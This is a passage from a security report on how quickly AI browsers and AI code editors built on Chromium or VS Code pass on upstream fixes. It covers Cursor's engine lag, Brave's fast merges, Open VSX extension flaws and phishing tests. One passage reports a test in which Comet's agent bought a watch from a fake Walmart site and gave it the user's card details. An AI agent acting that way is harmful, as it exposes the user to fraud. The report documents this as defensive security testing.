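The table is an illustration, not a forecast. With a 90-day lag, the formula predicts that attackers will exploit between 1.6 and 2 of the 200 flaws, while the figure implied by Mosk's data is about one. The averages of 10 and 60 days may therefore be too short for typical flaws, although late detection probably explains some of the difference.

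Attacks are also concentrated in the first few weeks after disclosure and then continue at a low rate for years, so the assumption of a constant daily chance is wrong. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data, half of the flaws that attackers began exploiting after disclosure had evidence of exploitation within 298 days. If the daily chance were constant, a quarter would have had it by about day 124, but a quarter had it by day 28, and another quarter took more than three and a half years. A maker therefore probably gains more by cutting its lag from 30 days to five than by cutting it from 60 to 35.

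The daily chance can also jump when someone publishes exploit code, as happened with WeChat in 2021. The formula doesn't apply to a flaw that attackers were using before the fix, because the first attack has already happened. Mandiant's average of −7 days also can't be used as *m*, which must be positive.

The formula also treats the 200 flaws as independent. In practice, an attacker who has one good exploit has less reason to develop a second, and several flaws in the same component may become easier to exploit together.

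Finally, the model estimates the chance that attackers exploit a flaw somewhere, most often in Chrome, not the chance that they attack a particular fork. The chance for a small AI browser is surely lower, perhaps by a large factor, but nobody has published the data needed to calculate that factor. Attackers have exploited popular products such as Samsung's browser and WeChat, and they may also attack an AI editor with fewer users because those users have valuable source code and credentials.

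## Merging upstream fixes while the product keeps changing

To cut its patch lag from a month to a few days, a fork's team has to repeat the merge for every upstream release. Google now releases fixes more often than it did a year ago, and the developers who can merge them are often the ones the fork's company also wants for new features.

### From an upstream release to a running update

The job has seven steps:

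1. Watch upstream for new versions and emergency fixes.
2. Combine the new upstream code with the product's own changes.
3. Resolve the conflicts between the two.
4. Build the product for every operating system it supports.
5. Test it, including the AI features that depend on the engine.
6. Release it, usually to a small share of users first.
7. Get users to restart.

Developers can do the second step in two ways. A *merge* brings upstream's new changes into the fork. A *rebase* starts from the new upstream version and reapplies the fork's own changes to it. Rebasing takes more care, but it keeps the fork's changes in a separate list, so the team can see how far the product has moved from upstream.

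A conflict arises when upstream and the fork have changed the same lines, and someone has to decide what the combined code should do. Merging tools miss other problems, such as when upstream changes how a function works in a file that the fork never touched. The fork's code may then still compile but work incorrectly, which only testing will catch.

The number of conflicts depends mainly on how much upstream code the fork has edited. Suppose a fork has changed 500 places in Chromium's files, and each new version alters 4% of those places. The team has to resolve 20 conflicts per version, which at two hours each is a week's work for one developer. A fork with 50 changed places would have two conflicts and need half a day. Atlas's engineers limited their changes to Chromium for this reason.

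Delaying merges lets conflicts accumulate. Electron's maintainers adopted a regular 12-week release schedule with version 6, and having the newest Chromium went from "a nice-to-have to a priority". They wrote in the project's tenth-anniversary post that this left less technical debt between upgrades.

Chrome's developers face the same problem because Chrome is itself downstream of other projects. It has more than 2,300 outside dependencies across Chromium and related projects and ships about 1,700 of them to users in some form. This year Google began moving all of them to automated pipelines that fetch the latest upstream versions, instead of waiting for someone to report a flaw in an old one.

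### The pace upstream now sets

Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined. The first releases of those two versions together had about 860 fixes, so the total presumably includes the smaller updates that followed. If so, a fork that merged only the first release of each major version would have received about a fifth of the fixes late.

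On September 8, 2026, Google halved the time between major versions to two weeks. Mason and Ravichandran (2026), in *Fresher features, faster fixes*, announced the change for Google and noted that Microsoft, Mozilla and Brave were adopting faster schedules too. Each version now has fewer fixes, but the number per week has not fallen:

| Chrome version | First release | Security fixes | Weeks since the previous version | Fixes per week |
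|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | June 30 | 433 | 4 | 108 |
| 151 | July | 370 | 4 | 93 |
| 152 | August 25 | 327 | 4 | 82 |
| 153 | September 8 | 230 | 2 | 115 |
| 157 | November 3 | 213 | 2 | 107 |
| 158 | November 17 | 204 | 2 | 102 |

The counts for Chrome 151 and 152 come from Google's release notes, and the count for Chrome 158 comes from Arntz (2026), *Chrome patches six critical flaws, two found with AI's help*. The table leaves out updates between major versions, some of which are the most urgent.

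In early September, a fork's team had to ship an emergency update and start on a major version within the same week. On September 3, Google fixed the V8 flaw CVE-2026-85046, the year's sixth exploited zero-day (Constantin, 2026, *Google patches multiple Chrome bugs including a V8 flaw*). Five days later, it released Chrome 153, which fixed another exploited flaw (Markovic, 2026, *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)*).

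Chrome gets security updates every week, and the pace may increase again because Google is testing two a week. TechRepublic's *Google Tests Twice-Weekly Chrome Security Updates as AI Finds More Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported in August that Google had not decided whether to make the twice-weekly schedule permanent.

### What a ten-day merge costs

If Google releases a major version every *T* days and a team ships each one *d* days later, the team's product is behind *d*/*T* of the time. A team that needs ten days was behind 36% of the time on the four-week cycle (10/28) and is behind 71% of the time on the two-week cycle (10/14). A team that needs 14 days or more is always behind on the two-week cycle.

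Each fix still reaches users ten days after Google releases it, and Google now releases many fixes sooner, so the change is not as bad for users as it looks from these percentages. The main risk is that the team runs out of time. If the ten days are working days, they fill the whole two weeks, and one illness or difficult bug would make the team late for the next version as well.

Smaller versions should each take less work, though. Suppose the team spent eight of its ten days on conflicts and two on building, testing and releasing. If a two-week version has half as many conflicts, the job takes six days, and the product is behind 43% of the time. Over four weeks, the work rises from ten days to twelve. Automating the build and the tests saves more time than it used to, because the team now does that work twice as often.

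A team can also start before Google's release. The schedule in *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*, which Mason and Ravichandran published in March, shows how much warning it gets:

| Stage of Chrome 153 | Old schedule | New schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Developers split it off from the main code | August 24 | August 17 |
| Beta release | August 26 | August 19 |
| Google builds the release candidate | September 8 | August 25 |
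| Stable release | September 22 | September 8 |

Google shortened the period before the release candidate by a week but left the two weeks after it unchanged. A team that starts its ten-day merge from the release candidate can finish four days before Chrome's stable release, and then needs to add only the last few changes. Starting then removes most of the lag, though the merge still takes as much work. Chrome's next version also branches before the current one ships, so the team may have two merges open at once.

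Brave appears to work this way. The page *github brave/brave-browser v1.94.115* on the release-tracking site NewReleases lists a test build of Brave with Chromium 152 on August 24, the day before Google released Chrome 152.

Small updates need their own schedule. A team that takes two days to merge each one is behind 29% of the time if Google ships one a week and 57% of the time if it ships two. Few teams could merge updates that often by hand.

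### Stable, Extended Stable or single fixes

A fork's maker can follow Chrome's regular Stable line, follow Extended Stable, or stay on an old version and backport individual fixes.

| Approach | Major merges a year | Who picks the fixes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow Stable | 26 | Google | Constant work |
| Follow Extended Stable | 6 or 7 | Google | Some fixes never arrive; websites may reject the browser |
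| Backport single fixes | As few as the maker likes | The maker | The work grows with every fix, and the maker may choose badly |

Google advises embedders, companies that build Chromium into their own products, to treat the two-week Stable line as the most secure choice. It offers Extended Stable to those who cannot keep up. Chromium's *Chrome Release Cycle*, written before the September change, explains why the slower line is less safe. Chromium's maintainers try to backport all important security fixes to it, but some are too complex or risky to backport, and larger protections may reach only the Stable line. They add fixes for every platform to the Extended Stable code, so Linux browser makers can use it too.

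Extended Stable has also fallen further behind Stable. It still gets a new major version every eight weeks, but Stable now gets four in that time instead of two. In November, Extended Stable was on version 156, so its next version should be 160.

In March, Gediminas Veiverys, who works on HP's Secure Browser, asked Chromium's developers how forks should cope with the new two-week release schedule. Several other maintainers joined the discussion, *Impact of the new 2-week release schedule on downstream fork integration* (Veiverys, 2026). Marshall Greenblatt of the Chromium Embedded Framework, which developers use to put Chromium inside other programs, doubted that most embedders would adopt a two-week cycle.

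Some websites block browsers whose version number looks old, even if they aren't missing any fixes. Yngve Pettersen of Vivaldi, which follows Extended Stable, said its users start to see warnings from these sites at least two weeks before the next Extended Stable version exists. He had often met Cloudflare's "Checking your browser" page himself, and Vivaldi was seriously considering reporting a newer version number than its real one. Veiverys replied that HP's browser had the same problem. This could be worse for an AI browser, because a site that blocks the browser also blocks its agent.

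Pettersen also asked Google to keep patching the old Extended Stable version for four weeks after releasing a new one, because many embedders ship a week or two late. Without an overlap, a team that needs ten days to change versions is on an unsupported version for ten days in every 56, or 18% of the time.

Veiverys pointed out that a browser that takes only every second Stable version would be out of date more of the time than before. If each merge takes ten days, the browser would be behind for ten days after the release of each version it takes and for the full two weeks of each version it skips, which is 24 days out of 28, or 86%. Google gives long support only to the versions it picks for Extended Stable, so the browser's maker would often have to backport fixes during the skipped weeks.

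Backporting every fix is no longer practical for a small team. Even at one hour per fix, the 204 fixes in Chrome 158 would take one developer more than five weeks, and the next version comes out after two weeks. Many fixes would take longer because they rely on other changes that the old version lacks. Backporting works better as an emergency measure, when a maker needs one exploited flaw fixed today and can adopt the full new version next week.

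For an AI browser, the best plan is probably to follow Stable and start each merge from the release candidate. A small team that cannot do this is safer on Extended Stable than on a Stable version it updates late.

### How Electron and VS Code pass fixes on

Most makers of AI desktop apps and editors leave the Chromium merge to Electron's maintainers, who aim to match Chrome's release dates. endoflife.date, a website that tracks software support periods, lists the usual delay after a Chrome release as one to two weeks.

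Electron supports three release lines at a time. Under its release policy, the newest gets every fix, the one before it gets most of them, and the oldest directly receives only security fixes. Within each line, only the latest minor release gets updates, so an app that stays on 42.0 receives nothing once 42.1 is out.

The policy is based on Chrome releasing a new version every four weeks and Electron every eight. When Google moved to four weeks in 2021, Electron's maintainers shortened their own cycle to match. Under Chrome's two-week cycle, they will release a major version every four weeks if they keep taking every second Chromium version, and each line will have about 12 weeks of support instead of 24. If they keep the eight-week cycle, they will skip three out of four Chromium versions and have more fixes to backport. The eight-week cycle would suit most app makers better, and it would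 match the pace of Extended Stable, whose backports Electron's maintainers could reuse.

VS Code has sped up to a new stable version every week, according to GitHub's (2026) summary of the May releases. But these weekly releases don't necessarily include an engine upgrade. According to Cursor's staff, VS Code was still moving to Electron 42 in July 2026, when Electron 43 was already out.

A fork of VS Code that makes few changes to the original can still pass fixes on quickly. VSCodium is a community build of VS Code without Microsoft's branding and usage tracking. Linux Compatible's *VSCodium 1.109.41146* describes an update with a backported fix for CVE-2026-2441, one of the Chromium flaws in the KEV catalogue.

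### Cursor's engine upgrades since October 2025

Cursor's users often paste the editor's version details into forum posts. The table uses those posts, the October bug report and Pedhapati's list from April to track the editor's engine over time.

| Date | Cursor version | Chromium in Cursor | Newest Chrome | Major versions behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 20, 2025 | 1.7.53 | 132 | 141 | 9 |
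| November 25, 2025 | 2.1.34 | 138 | 142 | 4 |
| Early 2026 | 2.4.28 | 142 | 144 | 2 |
| April 15, 2026 | Not stated | 142 | 147 | 5 |
| July 2026 | Not stated | 144 | 150 | 6 |

Cursor shipped a major feature release while still using an older engine. Komodo Research reports that Cursor 2.0 came out on October 29, 2025, with release notes that described new features but didn't mention Chromium or Electron. Users' screenshots from October 28 to 30 still showed the older engine, so the fixes that Cursor's security team expected by the end of the month probably came a little late. A post in *Are you sure Cursor 2.1 really running VS Code 1.105?* shows that the fixes had arrived by November 25.

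Cursor then caught up quickly. By early 2026 it was only two major versions behind Chrome, as a customer noted in *What's Cursor's policy on keeping Chromium/Electron versions current?*. That gap is normal for a program that depends on Electron. By July the gap had grown to six versions, but it was still three versions smaller than in October 2025, because Cursor's engine had advanced 12 versions since then while Chrome had advanced nine.

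The larger problem is that Cursor is repeatedly on Electron lines near the end of their support. In November it moved to Electron 37, which lost support in January when Electron released version 40 (Electron, 2026). In April it was on the oldest supported line. In July it was on Electron 40, which was due to lose support on June 30, according to Electron's published timeline. Each upgrade left only a few weeks or months before the next one was due.

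Cursor took some smaller updates in between. A user's post in *How does Cursor track with Visual Studio Code releases?* shows Electron 34.5.1 in June 2025, while the October build had 34.5.8. Both versions contained Chromium 132, but the later one may have had added security fixes.

The VS Code part of the product followed a separate timetable. Cursor was on VS Code 1.99 in autumn 2025, when gabrielws asked about an update in *Cursor Still on VSCode 1.99.3* and learned that there was no fixed timeline. In November, Cursor 2.1 began to report version 1.105.1, but this number only described which extensions it claimed to support. In *Cursor 2.1 seems to lack ESM extension support*, Microsoft's sample extension failed to start, and Cursor's staff confirmed that the editor was still built on an earlier version of VS Code.

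A buyer should therefore check Cursor's Electron and Chromium versions, which describe real components, and ignore its VS Code version when judging security.

Cursor's reported VS Code version was still 1.105.1 when VS Code had reached 1.125, according to a customer's forum post titled *Request*. Cursor moved to 1.128 in mid-July 2026 and was still there on October 13. VS Code reached 1.145 on November 4, according to Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026). At one version a week, VS Code would have been at about 1.142 on October 13, 14 versions ahead of Cursor.

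### What Cursor's staff say

Cursor's staff have given several explanations for the delays. In *How often is the underlying VS Code Extension API updated in Cursor?*, they said they update Electron, Node.js, Chromium and security patches on a separate schedule from the full editor, which they bring up to date with VS Code only from time to time. This is sensible, because an engine upgrade should not have to wait for hundreds of unrelated editor changes. It also fits the record, since Cursor upgraded the engine twice during a period of constant complaints about the VS Code base.

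Cursor's staff gave the most detailed answer in July 2026, in another forum thread titled *Request*, after a customer asked for Electron 43 and Chromium 150. They said they deliberately follow VS Code's Electron version instead of jumping ahead, because every engine upgrade can break something and "upstream absorbs that risk first". They had once moved straight to Electron 42 and had to undo it because of bugs in upstream's own code. They also said they continuously backport upstream security fixes.

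The failed upgrade is a good reason for caution. A broken editor interrupts every customer's work, while an old engine harms only those who are attacked. But under this policy Cursor can never be faster than Microsoft, and in practice it was slower. The promise of continuous backports is also harder to keep on Electron 40, because Electron's maintainers stopped supplying fixes once that version lost support. Cursor or Microsoft would then have had to backport the fixes themselves.

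Customers asked again in the same thread in October and later. Staff answered that nothing had changed since October 13 and that they could not give a date for a new VS Code or Electron version. Nobody said in those later posts which Chromium version Cursor was using, but if it was still 144 when Chrome 158 came out on November 17, Cursor was 14 major versions behind.

### Whether new features crowd out maintenance

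Critics of AI editors often argue that their makers neglect maintenance because they are racing to add features. Cursor's staff came close to confirming this for the VS Code base in spring 2026, when they told alex-jitbit in *Any plans to keep up with VSCode?!* that updating it was "not currently in our short-term plans". They were working instead on Cursor's own versions of some Microsoft extensions. Around the same time, the company released Cursor 3, a new interface for running many agents in parallel, according to its *3.0 · Changelog*.

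Cursor has kept adding features. On November 6, while customers were still waiting for a newer base, it added live voice calls with its agents (Releasebot, *Cursor Updates & Release Notes*, 2026).

This is good evidence that Cursor put new features ahead of updating the editor's base. The evidence is weaker for the engine, because Cursor upgraded it at least three times between October 2025 and July 2026, and its staff blamed bugs rather than a shortage of developers for the failed move to Electron 42. Nobody outside the company knows how many people work on either task.

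Comparing Cursor with other forks helps separate the possible causes of its delay. Windsurf has a similar product and the same two upstream projects, yet it listed a newer engine in October 2025, before Cursor did. VSCodium, a small project, moved to VS Code 1.105 that month, according to NewReleases' *github VSCodium/vscodium 1.105.06808*, while Cursor was still on 1.99. So a long chain of upstream projects does not by itself make a fork months late. But VSCodium makes few changes of its own, so it has few conflicts to resolve. Cursor's delay may come from the number of its changes as much as from its priorities, and a company that adds features by editing upstream files will have both problems.

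Brave is the best evidence that a company can add AI features and keep its engine current. It has been changing its browser's AI assistant, Leo, every few weeks. Most of the Brave dates below come from Releasebot's *Brave Release Notes* (2026). The Chrome 156 date is inferred from Google's two-week schedule.

| Chromium update | Google | Brave | Patch lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency fix for CVE-2026-85046 | September 3 | By September 5 | At most 2 days |
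| Version 156 | October 20 | October 22 | 2 days |
| Version 157 | November 3 | November 5, on Android | 2 days |
| Emergency fix for CVE-2026-125350 | November 9 | November 10 | 1 day |
| Version 157.0.8103.78 | November 11 | November 12 | 1 day |
| Version 158 | November 17 | November 18 | 1 day |

In September, Google released an emergency fix in Chrome 152.0.7977.82, according to BugsToday's *Chrome Just Patched Another Zero-Day. Attackers Were Already Using It* (2026). The next day, Brave had a test build with Chromium 152.0.7977.83. NewReleases' *github brave/brave-browser v1.94.121* lists that build alongside newer test versions numbered 1.96 and 1.97. Cubbins (2026) reported Brave's release on September 5 in *Brave issues urgent emergency patch for actively exploited zero day*. Brave's developers had added the fix to the version people were already using, so they did not have to finish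 the next version first.

Brave lists a newer Chromium as the only change in its November 10 and 12 releases. Its November 18 release combined Chromium 158 with new AI models, interface changes and bug fixes, according to Brave (2026). Being able to ship an engine update by itself is probably the most useful practice for other makers to copy, because an urgent fix then never has to wait for an unfinished feature.

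Comparing Brave with Cursor is not entirely fair, because Brave takes Chromium directly, with no Electron or VS Code in between. Brave also has years of experience as a browser company, and its customers expect it to act like one. But a new AI browser also takes Chromium directly, so its maker cannot blame a long chain of dependencies for a lag of several weeks.

### AI help with merging

Makers of AI products can use AI to help merge upstream fixes. VS Code has offered suggested resolutions for merge conflicts since version 1.105, and developers can adjust them before accepting, according to AlternativeTo's *Visual Studio Code 1.105 adds AI merge help, MCP marketplace* (2025). The announcement doesn't include a success rate.

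Google has described a more ambitious system for writing security fixes in Chrome. One AI agent drafts several possible fixes, and another picks the best and criticises it. The two repeat this process, imitating human code review. Other agents write tests for all the systems Chrome supports, which Google says saves up to weeks of developer time. A developer then reviews the result. The models now draft fixes for most vulnerabilities, but Google has not published the share that developers accept or how many accepted fixes later prove wrong.

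Merging an existing fix into changed code should often be easier than writing a new one, because upstream's developers have already worked out what the fix has to do. But a model may resolve a merge conflict by keeping the fork's old lines and dropping the new security check. The flaw will then remain, even though the product will compile, appear to work and have a current version number.

A tool's success rate on single conflicts can also overstate how well it handles a whole merge. If a tool resolves 95% of conflicts correctly and its errors are independent, the chance that it resolves all the conflicts in a merge with 40 of them correctly is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. At 99% per conflict, the chance rises to 67%, so about one merge in three would still contain an error. A developer therefore has to review the tool's work, at least in code that affects security.

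A maker can measure a merge tool's success rate on its own code. Its repository contains every past merge and shows how its developers resolved each one, so the maker can have the tool redo last year's merges, run upstream's tests and its own, and compare the results with what the team shipped. The most important result is the number of security fixes the tool lost. The maker should also count the hours developers spent checking the tool's merges, since a tool that saves no time once review is included does not shorten the lag.

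AI may help a small team most with merge tasks that are easy to check, such as changing function names to match upstream or repairing a failed build. The compiler and tests catch many of the mistakes in these tasks. Makers of AI editors are well placed to try this because their products can already edit many files at once.

### Getting users to restart

A fast merge is of little use if customers leave the old version running. Arntz notes that even Chrome's automatic updates can fall behind when someone never closes the browser or when an extension blocks the update.

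Google is trying to make Chrome's update restarts less disruptive. Mac programs often keep running after the user closes the last window, so since version 150, Chrome on a Mac restarts itself when an update is waiting and no windows are open. Google is also developing *dynamic patching*, which would replace Chrome's background processes one at a time while the browser stays open. TechRepublic found no release date for it. Developers who want dynamic patching in their fork will probably have to adapt their own update system.

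Google recommends that employers use a Chrome setting called RelaunchNotification, which begins with a gentle reminder to restart the browser to apply an update and can force a restart after a period the employer chooses. An AI product sold to businesses should have a similar setting.

A forced restart is harder when the product runs an agent, because the agent may be halfway through a long task when the update arrives. The maker can save the agent's work regularly so that it can continue after the restart, and can install the update between tasks. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the safest choice is to stop the agent from opening new web pages until the update is running, even if its other work continues.

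A bad update released to everyone at once may break the product for every customer. Chrome's developers release a new version to a small percentage of users first and watch for problems, and it normally reaches everyone within one to two weeks. A fork that copies this schedule adds up to two weeks to the patch gap for the last users to receive an update. A maker can use the slow rollout for features and a much faster one for engine-only updates, which change less and are easier to undo.

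## Checking the extension stores and services that a fork must replace

A fork copies source code but not the services that Google and Microsoft run for their own products. Even a team that merges every upstream fix on time still has to replace those services. A reviewer should check four of them:

| Service | What it does | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Extension store | Supplies extensions and their updates | Who screens the extensions, and whether the maker can remove a malicious one from customers' machines |
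| Phishing protection | Blocks known fraudulent websites | Whether it works when the agent opens a page as well as when the user does |
| Remote switch | Turns off a faulty feature without a new version | Whether the maker has one, and how soon it takes effect |
| Update servers | Deliver new versions of the product | Who holds the keys that sign updates, and which other systems can reach the servers |

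Most Chromium browsers can install extensions from Google's store, so finding a replacement store is mainly a problem for forks of VS Code.

### Why forks of VS Code use Open VSX

Microsoft's terms allow only its own products to use the VS Code extension store. Koi, a company that sells software for vetting extensions, explains that this restriction led to Open VSX, a public registry that any compatible editor can use. The nonprofit Eclipse Foundation runs the registry, and Cursor, Windsurf, VSCodium and Google's Antigravity depend on it. Loungou (2026) reports in *Eclipse Foundation Launches Open VSX Managed Registry* that it has over 12,000 extensions and 300 million downloads a month.

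The foundation argues in *Open VSX and software sovereignty in the era of AI-driven developer tools* that a neutral registry lets companies distribute extensions without a competitor's approval. This matters to Cursor because Microsoft sells a rival coding assistant, GitHub Copilot.

Cursor switched to the Open VSX extension registry in mid-2025, according to the forum thread *Some extensions are suddenly blocked from Cursor*. Developers have to publish their extensions there separately, so some are missing or outdated, as Cursor's staff acknowledge in *Extensions do not appear*. One customer, replying to Cursor's *Extension Marketplace Changes*, complained that the registry's copy of Microsoft's database extension was five years old. An extension that old may well have unfixed security flaws. Cursor publishes its own versions of many popular extensions to fill the gaps, which gives Cursor's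 own engineers more code to maintain.

Cursor's slow updates to its VS Code base made the problem worse. Until version 2.1, the editor used an old version of VS Code's extension interface, which hid newer releases of some extensions, according to a post in *OpenVSX Alternatives*. A customer could therefore miss a security fix that an extension's author had already published on Open VSX.

Cursor's staff suggest installing missing extensions by hand from a downloaded file. Extensions installed this way may not update automatically, so an employer should keep a list of them. Cursor has also let users switch to another extension store, though it doesn't officially support this. Developers who switch to Microsoft's store may be breaking Microsoft's terms.

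### The flaw in the registry's publishing process

Anyone who can publish updates to popular editor extensions can run programs on many computers. On May 4, 2025, Koi's researchers reported a flaw in the system that automatically published new versions of selected extensions on Open VSX. The system ran outside code without isolating it from a secret token, and anyone who obtained the token could publish a new version of any extension on Open VSX.

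Koi estimated that over ten million developers relied on Open VSX. Its estimates for the desktop editors Cursor, Windsurf, VSCodium and Arduino add up to only 2.9 million, but the flaw could still have reached millions of personal machines. Most of the other developers it counted use editors that run in a browser or on a server, and Koi conceded that the harm in web-based editors would depend on how each was set up.

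The Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Open VSX Registry Security Advisory* confirmed the flaw but described a narrower danger, because an attacker would first have needed control of an extension on the automatic publishing list. The foundation also said the token could not overwrite already published versions, whereas Koi said it could. This disagreement matters little, because editors usually install new versions automatically.

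The registry's developers proposed a first fix within two days and went through six proposals with Koi in May. On June 24, 51 days after the report, they deployed the final fix, which isolated the code that builds extensions. They also replaced the token. Seven weeks is a long time to leave such a flaw open, although the repeated reviews suggest it was hard to fix properly.

The foundation then audited the extensions that the system had published. It found no evidence of an attack but deactivated 81 versions of 65 extensions as a precaution. It recommended that the registry's operators replace the all-powerful token with separate ones for each publisher, and consider ending automatic publishing.

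### Recommended extensions that nobody had published

VS Code contains a list of extensions to recommend in particular situations. If a developer has the PostgreSQL database installed, for example, the editor suggests an extension for it. Cursor, Windsurf and Antigravity inherited this list, but some of the recommended extensions did not exist on Open VSX. Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* reports that nobody had registered their names there. An attacker could have registered one and published an extension under it, which the editors would then have recommended to their users.

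Koi's researchers registered six of the names and uploaded empty extensions, clearly labelled as placeholders. More than 1,000 developers installed them anyway, including over 500 who installed the PostgreSQL one. People evidently trust what their editor recommends without reading the description.

Cursor fixed the problem on December 1, 2025, a week after Koi reported it. Google twice closed the report on Antigravity without a fix before accepting it on November 26. It removed 13 extensions from the list a month later and marked the problem as fixed on January 1, 2026. Koi says Windsurf never responded, but The Hacker News (2026) lists Windsurf among the companies that shipped a fix, so it may have fixed the problem without replying. The Eclipse Foundation checked the other names on the editors' lists and removed unofficial contributors from them.

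Microsoft had no reason to change the list, because it pointed to Microsoft's own store. The danger arose when other companies combined the list with a different store. A fork's developers should therefore search the inherited code for every reference to a service they have replaced.

### Malicious extensions in both stores

Attackers have also published malicious extensions on Open VSX. In autumn 2025, some used publishing tokens that extension developers had leaked by mistake. Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) says that the registry revoked the tokens and introduced a token format that makes leaks easier to find. Koi, which named the malware GlassWorm, had described it as a self-spreading worm. The foundation disputed that description but accepted that Koi's report raised valid concerns.

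In March 2026, the foundation announced checks that run before an extension appears in the registry. *Open VSX Registry surpasses 300 million monthly downloads* (Loungou, 2026) says the checks look for imitation names, exposed credentials and known malicious patterns, and hold suspicious uploads for review. Some fakes have still got through. In August, *Fake Open VSX Extensions Harvest Private Repo and CI Data* (Mascellino, 2026) reported 77 counterfeit extensions, 19 of which collected information about private code repositories and build systems.

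The registry also keeps a list of malicious extensions. In August, it removed three names from that list so that the publishers whom attackers had impersonated could claim them (Gooding, 2026, *Open VSX Unblocks Extension IDs Used in Malware Campaign*). A company with a popular extension in Microsoft's store should register its name on Open VSX before an impostor does. A fork's maker should also display the registry's warnings inside the editor. After Cursor's switch, a customer noted that some extensions had warning signs on the Open VSX website but not in Cursor.

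Microsoft's store has malicious extensions too. *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* (Boychenko, 2026) reported in October that two malicious colour themes had thousands of installs across the two stores. Moving a team from Cursor back to VS Code would not remove the risk. Employers can reduce it in either editor by allowing only approved extensions, and those that want more control can run their own copy of the Open VSX software.

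Since April 2026, the foundation has also sold a managed service to companies that depend on Open VSX, with AWS, Google and Cursor as its first customers. The foundation promises 99.95% availability, which allows a little over four hours offline a year. That promise is useful to a fork's maker, but it doesn't guarantee that extensions are free of malware.

### Remote switches and update servers

Google can turn off a faulty Chrome feature by changing a setting on its servers, often faster than it could ship a new version. A company that forks Chromium normally has to set up its own servers for this. A reviewer should ask the company to demonstrate turning off a feature this way on a test machine, because an untested switch may fail in an emergency. The company also needs its own update servers, and an attacker who controlled those could send malicious code to every customer.

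An attack on Cursor in October 2026 shows why these systems should be separate. Cursor gets its extensions from Open VSX but delivers them to customers from its own cache. On October 29, an attacker used a stolen credential to put malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in that cache. They stayed there for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users received one, according to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*. Open VSX's checks could not have caught the malicious copies because Open VSX never held them.

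Cursor traced the attack to an access key it had issued to Fireworks, an outside company that trained and ran AI models for it. The key gave the attacker access to stored data containing other credentials, which the attacker used to reach more of Cursor's internal tools. A review of a fork's extension store should therefore include the suppliers whose access could give an attacker a way into the store.

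Cursor removed the malicious version, then shut down its whole extension store and rebuilt it. The shutdown was sensible because Cursor could not yet be sure that the other extensions were safe. But uninstalling the extension did not necessarily clean an affected computer, because the malware left other files behind. Cursor's *Security notice* from the day of the attack named only version 2.1.313, but the company's account two weeks later also listed 2.1.312, so customers who had acted on the first notice needed to check again.

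The attacker did not reach Cursor's application updates, which ship from a separate system, and the company says no signing keys were exposed. Without this separation, the attacker might have reached far more than 5,000 people. A maker can protect extensions similarly by signing each one with a key kept off the store's servers and having the editor reject any extension without a valid signature.

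### Phishing protection in AI browsers

Google maintains lists of known fraudulent websites, which Chrome uses to warn people before they open one. Other developers can use the lists through Safe Browsing for non-commercial products or Web Risk for commercial ones. The maker of an AI browser has to connect its product to one of these services or find another supplier.

LayerX, a security company, tested five browsers with the 100 newest phishing pages from public databases such as OpenPhish and PhishTank. It later ran a similar test on Atlas with 103 malicious pages.

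| Browser | Pages tested | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge | 100 | 54% |
| Google Chrome | 100 | 47% |
| Dia | 100 | 46% |
| Comet | 100 | 7% |
| Genspark | 100 | 7% |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 103 | 5.8% |

LayerX sells a browser add-on that blocks phishing, and it reported a 98% rate for its own product. It has an interest in making browsers look unsafe, but that does not easily explain why Dia did as well as Chrome while Comet did so badly. The test used only 100 pages, so each rate could be off by about ten percentage points. The order of Edge, Chrome and Dia therefore means little, but the gap between them and Comet is much too large to be due to chance.

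LayerX also claimed that Atlas users were "nearly 90% more vulnerable" to phishing than users of other browsers. LayerX's own figures show that Atlas let through about 1.8 times as many pages as Chrome. Even that comparison is approximate, because the two browsers were not tested on exactly the same pages.

Chrome and Dia agreed on 97% of the pages, which suggests that Dia uses Google's lists. LayerX concluded that Comet did not use them, because the few pages Comet stopped had faulty security certificates. Yet Comet's settings showed Safe Browsing as turned on. Moonlock's *AI browsers are clueless about phishing and scams, study finds* reports that Guardio, another security company, found Safe Browsing active, but that Comet's agent could still open a page that Safe Browsing should have blocked. Perplexity may have changed Comet between the tests, or the protection may have covered only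 some ways of opening a page.

The second possibility is especially worrying in an AI browser. In another test, Guardio's researchers asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart site. The agent completed the purchase and gave the site the user's card details.

A reviewer can test this in a few minutes without visiting a real phishing site, because Google provides harmless pages that should trigger the warning. The reviewer should open one by hand and then ask the agent to open it. If the warning appears only when the reviewer opens the page, the agent is browsing without the protection described in the settings.

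Independent evidence on AI browsers is scarce. AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Phishing Comparative Test* tested six browsers against 250 phishing pages in November 2025, but did not include Comet, Atlas or Dia. An older test by the British consumer group Which? found that Chrome blocked only 25% of phishing pages on a Mac, while Firefox blocked 78%. Results depend heavily on which pages are used, so a buyer should compare browsers only within the same test.

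LayerX's results are also about a year old. Perplexity may have improved Comet since then, and OpenAI has withdrawn Atlas. The browser inside OpenAI's desktop app needs the same check, even if Chrome does well on it.

### Inherited flaws and added flaws

A fork can have two kinds of security flaw. An *inherited flaw* is in code from upstream, and the maker's main job is to merge the fix promptly. An *added flaw* is in the maker's own code or services, or in how the maker combined inherited code with something else. Nobody upstream will fix an added flaw, and comparing Chromium versions will not reveal it.

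| | Inherited flaw | Added flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The old V8 flaw in Cursor | The missing full-screen notice in Dia |
| Who usually finds it | Upstream's developers and outside researchers | The maker, or researchers who study that product |
| Who writes the fix | Upstream's developers | The maker |
| What a buyer can check | The engine version and the list of backported fixes | Independent security tests and the list of features with special powers |

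The list of recommended extensions came from upstream, but the flaw counts as added because it appeared only when the makers changed extension stores. Whether a flaw counts as added depends on who can fix it, regardless of who wrote the file.

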